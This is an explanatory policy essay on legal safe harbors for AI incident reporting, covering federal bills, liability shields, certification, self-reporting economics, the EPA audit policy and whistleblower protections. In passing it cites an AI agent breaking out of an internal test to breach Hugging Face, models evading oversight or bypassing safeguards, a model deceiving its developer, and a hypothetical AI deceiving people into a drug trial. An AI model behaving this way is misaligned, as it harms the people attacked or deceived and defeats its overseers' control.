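On November 12, 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, recommended that federal agencies relax enforcement for companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Agencies should give these companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The task force argued that existing security standards may be out of date because AI has helped attackers.

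Accounts differ on which companies this would help. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), cited an unnamed official who said the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents, and that fear of enforcement was discouraging the exchange of important information. The French technology journalist Marchive (2026) wrote in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* that the task force was encouraging agencies not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

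Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) suggests that the protection was instead meant for critical infrastructure providers. It cites an administration spokesperson who said the group had discussed how these providers could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael's work on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents was a separate item. The newsletter also describes the beneficiaries as companies affected by AI-driven attacks.

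This second reading has better support because it rests on an attributed statement and an independent summary, while the first comes from an anonymous official. It would mean that the flexibility helps Hugging Face, the victim, but not OpenAI. A developer could still benefit if someone hacked it, and agencies might interpret "companies that voluntarily report" more broadly than the task force intended.

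No agency appears to have adopted the recommendation by early December. The Federal Trade Commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the task force and attended the meeting, but 金融界 reported that the commission had signaled weeks earlier that it would take legal action against AI companies over product safety.

If agencies adopted the proposed safe harbor, it would provide relief from penalties, but it would not bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits. In the published accounts, only bad faith disqualifies a company, so one that had ignored a known flaw might still qualify by promptly reporting the consequences.

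Another objection is that if AI is making attacks more dangerous, this is an awkward time to ease the pressure on companies to defend themselves. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee made a related complaint about banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize a bank, because those policies could obstruct the oversight that AI-enabled risks require.

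### The federal reporting bills

Two proposals in Congress would replace the task force's political pressure with a legal duty to report. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. The bill would give developers seven days from discovery to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). These include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, unauthorized access to model weights (the parameters that determine a model's behavior), and incidents involving chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats.

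This would cover breakouts much more clearly than the state laws do, since it does not seem to require mass casualties or proof of catastrophic risk. But published accounts mention no protection for the company or its report. In the most serious cases, the Commerce Department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours. That makes sense for an early-warning system, but a company could not count on confidentiality unless the law limited what Congress and the department could release.

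The other proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also required developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. They later reduced it to the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the revised bill's main parts as transparency requirements, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency authority and preemption (federal law overriding state law).

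None of these parts protects reports. Preemption could still make reporting less burdensome, because a developer might deal with one federal regime instead of several state ones. The original draft had blanket preemption, while the FRONTIER Act limits it to three specific functions. The objection to both is that states could lose power to act before anyone knows whether the federal system works. Moran's bill is narrower, and Moran thinks a standalone reporting bill has a better chance of passing. Any bill Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will have to start again in the new Congress.

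### The RISE Act

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from lawsuits in return for documentation. The immunity would cover errors by an AI product when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer, engineer or financial adviser, uses it to serve a client. It would not apply when a consumer relies on a chatbot directly, or when an AI system breaks out during testing.

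To qualify, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Publish a model card, which describes how the developer built and tested the system and where it performs badly, and a model specification, which sets out how the system should behave. The developer could redact trade secrets that have no bearing on safety.
2. Give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limits, ways of failing and appropriate uses.
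3. Update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way in which the product fails.

The developer would lose the immunity for recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud. The third condition is the closest the bill comes to incident reporting, because a company that learned of a dangerous error would have to disclose the weakness to keep its protection, though not who was hurt or how.

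Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model misses a tumor. The patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice, and Lummis's premise is that a trained professional who knows the tool's limits should be responsible for relying on it. But if the doctor used the tool as a careful doctor would, the malpractice claim fails, the bill's immunity blocks the claim against a merely negligent developer, and the patient bears the loss. This gap is serious, and better documentation narrows it only in cases where the documentation would have led the doctor to act differently. Congress has not passed the bill.

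### Private certification

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposed a voluntary certification system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organizations to set safety standards and inspect developers. Developers that earned a certificate would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models.

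Developers might shop for the most lenient certifier. Ball responds that the government could revoke a lax certifier's license, and the developers it had certified would then lose their protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid certifiers with poor reputations, but the threat is credible only if the government is willing to expose several major companies to lawsuits at once.

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took up the same idea. The state attorney general would designate the private certifiers. The stronger version gave a developer an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury or property damage if its model was certified when the harm occurred, so a plaintiff could prove carelessness and still lose. Amendments weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The plaintiff could then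 win with enough contrary evidence, but that evidence is hard to get without access to the developer's records. The bill did not pass in 2025.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a different framework but raises two problems that apply here. It treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop for a developer's other obligations. It also questions the need to build a private inspection industry from scratch for about five frontier companies, when government assessors could be faster and more independent.

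Ball has since joined OpenAI, which would benefit from this kind of protection. This doesn't refute Ball's earlier argument, but it is relevant to weighing Ball's current advocacy. Part of the idea has also reached the White House. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such an organization would not by itself give its members a defense in court.

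### What AI companies have asked for

Companies have mostly asked for preemption, which people often confuse with relief from lawsuits. If Congress preempted state AI statutes, a developer could escape the reporting duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Hugging Face could still bring a negligence claim, because negligence is part of each state's general tort law. Relief from tort claims could end Hugging Face's case and leave the reporting duties in place. A broadly worded federal law could remove the reporting duties and end the case.

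In its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the federal government access to models and share what they learned. In return, they would receive liability protections, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI complained of 781 AI bills in the states that year. The protections did not depend on reporting incidents, and a company could have received them before anyone knew how candid it would be.

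Google also supported preemption in its submission the same month. It separately argued that developers should not be held responsible for misuse because they often have little or no visibility into how customers use their models. This argument is reasonable when a customer modifies a model or hides its activity, but much weaker when an agent runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer has the logs.

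Anthropic disagreed more about the timing of a national standard than about the principle. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation because Congress had nothing to replace state regulation with. He accepted that a federal transparency standard could later supersede state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September.

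The campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws continued. AI firms launched several political groups to oppose state regulation, and the largest had raised more than $100 million by late 2025, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Two earlier executive orders from the Trump administration also asserted federal preemption, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). However, an executive order cannot displace state law on its own authority, so companies still need Congress to pass a preemption law.

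The companies disagreed more sharply over lawsuits in 2026. OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill, which is separate from the state's reporting law, would have protected developers from the largest claims they could face, but not smaller ones.

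The value of such protection depends on how much liability developers would otherwise face. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that lawmakers and legal experts were still debating whether hacking law, the Federal Trade Commission's rules or a new statute could make developers liable for what their agents do. Enacting immunity now would settle part of that debate before a court had ruled on it.

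## Would safe harbor shield negligent developers, and could incidents come to light without it?

Liability immunity would shield negligent developers by design, because it would block the claims of ordinary carelessness that many injured people would have to bring. Report protection would shield them only where a plaintiff cannot prove the case without the report, and penalty relief does not affect lawsuits. Critics of safe harbor therefore object mainly to immunity. They argue that lawsuits compensate people injured by AI systems and make developers take care, and that immunity weakens both effects. They also argue that immunity is unnecessary because the law can require companies to report incidents. The claims about lawsuits are well founded, but the claim that immunity is unnecessary is weaker, because a reporting requirement is hard to enforce when only the developer knows about the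 incident.

### The case for keeping lawsuits

A developer that trains or deploys a powerful model creates risks that fall mostly on other people. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued that liability corrects this by making the developer pay for the harm. Weil prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. A negligence rule only requires established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliable. A developer that pays for all the harm has a reason to look for better precautions.

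No company could pay for a true catastrophe, so Weil proposes charging companies for that risk earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Weil imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a risky drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensation. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each plaintiff would receive another $20 million. Weil concedes that American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and resist awards this far above the actual loss, so the proposal would need a change in the law.

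Immunity would remove the cases this scheme depends on. Weil rejects even the milder compromise in the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, which capped nuclear power producers' liability and required them to carry insurance up to the cap. Weil argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but have no equivalent rules for frontier AI.

The same reasoning counts against SB 813, California's certification bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), which analyzed the March 2025 version, described the bill's protection as "civil immunity" for harms caused by a certified model. A certified developer would have had little financial reason to do more than its certifier required. *Putting Private Governance into Action*, an essay defending this kind of certification, replies that the safe harbor would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly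 negligent conduct, and that the certifier could withdraw it from a developer that broke the rules. These limits would still leave ordinary negligence protected.

Advocates for injured people put more weight on compensation. A letter from the University of San Diego (2025) supported California's AB 316, which bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The letter argued that allowing this defense would leave injured Californians without recourse and remove a reason for developers to be careful.

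A right to sue does little to help someone who doesn't know that an AI system caused the harm. Victims can benefit from a report even if they can't use it in court, as long as they learn that the incident happened and can get the logs. The Institute for Law & AI has argued that more transparency would make liability work better. That is a reason to want reports, but also to be wary of protecting them so broadly that the basic facts stay hidden.

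Heavier liability also gives companies more reason not to report incidents. In Weil's drug trial, a frank report about the deception could raise liability from $10 million to $2.01 billion. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots without doing much about catastrophic risk. Weil proposes setting punitive damages according to how closely the small harm correlates with the large risk. But a company can also conceal a warning shot, which usually costs less than preventing it.

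SB 53 and the EU AI Act already make it illegal not to report some incidents, as critics can point out. These laws work when an outsider can notice the event. Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken in, but nobody outside a company would notice a model that deceived its developer during an internal test. Even hospitals, which have far more outside witnesses than AI companies, reported only a third of the recorded harm events they were legally required to report.

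### When hiding is cheaper than reporting

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, the economists Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out when a company will report its own harmful act. Suppose it pays *r* if it reports. If it stays silent, the authorities find out with probability *p*, and it then pays *s*. A company that cares only about expected cost will report if *r* is no greater than *p* × *s*. The penalty for reporting must therefore be lower than *s* by at least *s* × (1 − *p*), which is a large reduction when discovery is unlikely.

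Suppose, for illustration, that an incident would cost a developer $100 million in fines and damages if it became known, and that 30% of hidden incidents come to light. If the developer hid the incident and was found out, it would also pay a $1 million fine, the maximum for a violation of SB 53. Reporting would cost $100 million, while hiding would cost 30% of $101 million, or $30.3 million on average, so the developer would hide the incident.

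Changing one number at a time, reporting becomes the cheaper choice only if relief reaches 70%, the fine for concealment exceeds about $233 million, or the chance of discovery exceeds about 99%. Smaller changes work in combination:

| Chance of discovery | Fine for concealment | Average cost of hiding | Relief needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1 million | $30.3 million | About 70% |
| 50% | $1 million | $50.5 million | About 50% |
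| 50% | $50 million | $75 million | 25% |
| 70% | $50 million | $105 million | None |

Relief of 70% barely weakens deterrence for incidents that a company would have hidden. The company would expect to pay $30.3 million on average if it hid the incident, and it pays $30 million for certain if it reports. Kaplow and Shavell's central result is that a well-set discount leaves the incentive to avoid harm unchanged and saves the authorities the cost of finding the people who come forward.

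If an incident was certain to surface, the same discount cuts what the company pays from $100 million to $30 million, and the public learns nothing it would not have learned anyway. The company's incentive to prevent such incidents falls by 70%. A safe harbor should therefore exclude events that the authorities already know about. Kaplow and Shavell similarly conclude that the reduction in punishment for confessing to the police should be large if the police have little evidence and small if they already have a lot.

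The phrase "already know about" needs careful drafting. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had announced the breach and blamed an AI agent but had not publicly identified the agent's developer. A rule that excluded every publicly known event would have denied OpenAI any relief, even though OpenAI identified itself as the developer. The better test is how likely investigators were to trace the agents to OpenAI without its help.

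The model ignores victims by assuming that society loses nothing when it forgives a sanction. If the whole $100 million is compensation, relief of 70% takes $70 million from injured people. If a regulator can waive only its own fines, the relief may be too small to encourage reporting. For example, if fines make up $20 million of the total and damages the other $80 million, reporting still costs $80 million after the regulator waives the entire fine, compared with $30.3 million for hiding the incident. Relief is easier to grant for near misses, because there is usually nobody to compensate.

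The model also omits reputation, which could encourage or discourage reporting. A public report may drive customers away, but so may the discovery of a cover-up. The model further assumes that the company knows what happened. Looking for incidents costs money and creates evidence, so a company may prefer not to look, and a discount for reporting can't lead a company to report an incident it never detected.

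### The EPA's audit policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a discount of this kind since 1995. Its audit policy waives the punitive part of a fine for a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days, generally corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent a repeat. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance gets a 75% reduction. In both cases, the company must still pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rules. According to *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007), the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, repeat violations, and disclosures made after the agency has announced an inspection.

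Companies used the policy mostly to disclose minor violations. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17% of the others. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one in the agency's ordinary administrative cases. In one early batch of 600 disclosed violations, 511 were a telephone company's failures to notify local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

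Part of this pattern follows from the exclusion of serious harm. Pfaff and colleagues offer another explanation, which fits the model. Because the EPA waives only the punitive part of a fine, disclosure saves a company money only when the punitive share exceeds the chance that the violation would go undetected. If the chance of discovery is 30%, that share must be above 70%. A company saves little by neglecting paperwork, so the fine is nearly all punitive. It saves a lot by skipping expensive pollution controls, and it must hand those savings back even if it discloses. An AI safe harbor that waived fines but left large damages in place could attract mostly minor reports for the same reason.

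Disclosure was associated with fewer accidents at some plants. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, matched 688 facilities that had used the policy with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. Among facilities that had to file data on toxic chemicals, accidental and other one-time releases fell by 20% after disclosure relative to the matched group, or about 0.35 a year from an average of 1.7. The fall was 23% at facilities with clean records, but only 7% at those with recent violations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

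This is decent evidence that disclosure can identify companies that are getting safer, but weaker evidence that leniency made them safer. The matching could not rule out that companies disclosed and had fewer accidents because they had just decided to take safety seriously.

Companies that disclosed also faced fewer inspections. Toffel and Short found 17% fewer air-pollution inspections after disclosure, with the reduction concentrated among facilities with clean records. Stafford found that hazardous waste facilities were also less likely to be inspected after disclosing, but the benefit was larger for those with poor records. Stafford warned that companies might disclose to keep inspectors away. An AI developer could do the same by volunteering minor incidents, so a regulator should not treat a steady flow of reports as proof of safety.

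Stafford also found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose than those unlikely to be inspected. This matches the model's prediction, but the wider evidence on inspections and disclosure is mixed.

State environmental laws allow a comparison between report protection and penalty relief. From the early 1990s, many states protected reports by making companies' internal environmental audits privileged. Some also granted penalty relief, which they called immunity, by waiving all government penalties for violations that companies reported. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, followed toxic emissions in 93 industries across all 50 states from 1989 to 2003. They estimated that privilege reduced emissions by about 8% to 16%, depending on the statistical model, and that complete immunity raised them by about 5% to 12%. The published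 version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), found effects in the same directions.

The result supports protecting the report while still penalizing the conduct, but the estimates are less reliable than they look. Twenty states had both protections and only six had just one, so it is hard to separate the two effects. The laws also may not have worked as intended. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) describes a survey-based study that found the laws made no difference to whether companies audited themselves or disclosed violations. Stoner and Miller both worked for the EPA, which opposed the state laws, though the study itself came from the legislatures' own association. If the laws did not lead companies to audit more, it is unclear why privilege would have reduced pollution.

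### Independent researchers

In the model, raising the chance that hidden problems come to light would lead to more reports without taking anything from victims. Outside researchers can do some of this by testing AI systems, but testing carries legal risk. To find out whether an AI system will help with a crime or leak private data, a researcher often has to try to make it do so, which may break the company's terms of service. The company can then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that policy does not bind companies, and it is unclear how much AI testing counts as security research.

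*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would agree not to take legal action against researchers who test its systems in good faith, in the public interest and according to established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not close their accounts for such work. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not have sole discretion to decide what counts as good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time gave them that discretion, so a researcher whose results embarrassed either company had to trust it to judge their good faith.

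Anthropic and OpenAI have since run bug bounties that pay selected researchers for finding ways around their models' safeguards. These programs are useful but narrower than the proposal, because the company chooses who takes part and what they look for.

When a safe harbor covers outside researchers, the company grants the protection and remains liable for whatever they find. The main limit is that researchers can test a company's released models but cannot see its logs or unreleased models. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test, so no outside tester would have found the problem first.

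### Employees

Employees can see problems that outside researchers cannot. Under SB 53, employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not retaliate against them for such disclosures or use contracts to prevent them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

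The protection has much the same gap as the state's reporting duty. An employee who wanted to disclose a breach like the one at Hugging Face might struggle to connect it to what the act defines as a catastrophe. The rules also don't cover engineers in other roles, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.

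In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of AI Act violations since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and the AI Office runs a confidential channel for them. But the protection is for reporting violations, and lawyers still disagree about whether some breakouts are violations.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would fill part of the gap in US protection for AI whistleblowers. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security vulnerability, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Workers whose employers retaliated could seek reinstatement, double back pay and damages, and could not sign these rights away.

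Protecting employees who report incidents leaves the company open to fines and lawsuits, and an injured person may gain a witness. It also gives the company more reason to report. In the illustrative example, if employees raised the chance of discovery from 30% to 50%, the relief needed to make reporting worthwhile would fall from about 70% to about 50%. If the safe harbor also excluded events that the regulator already knew about, the company would have to report before an employee did to qualify.

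Protection from retaliation does little for an employee who helped cause the incident. The engineer who misconfigured a test environment may know more than anyone about why it failed, but may fear personal blame more than being fired for speaking up. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, observe that leniency schemes for companies often also shield the employees involved, while schemes for employees who report on their own are rare. NASA's aviation reporting system offers pilots individual relief, and an AI version could do the same for engineers without reducing their employer's liability.
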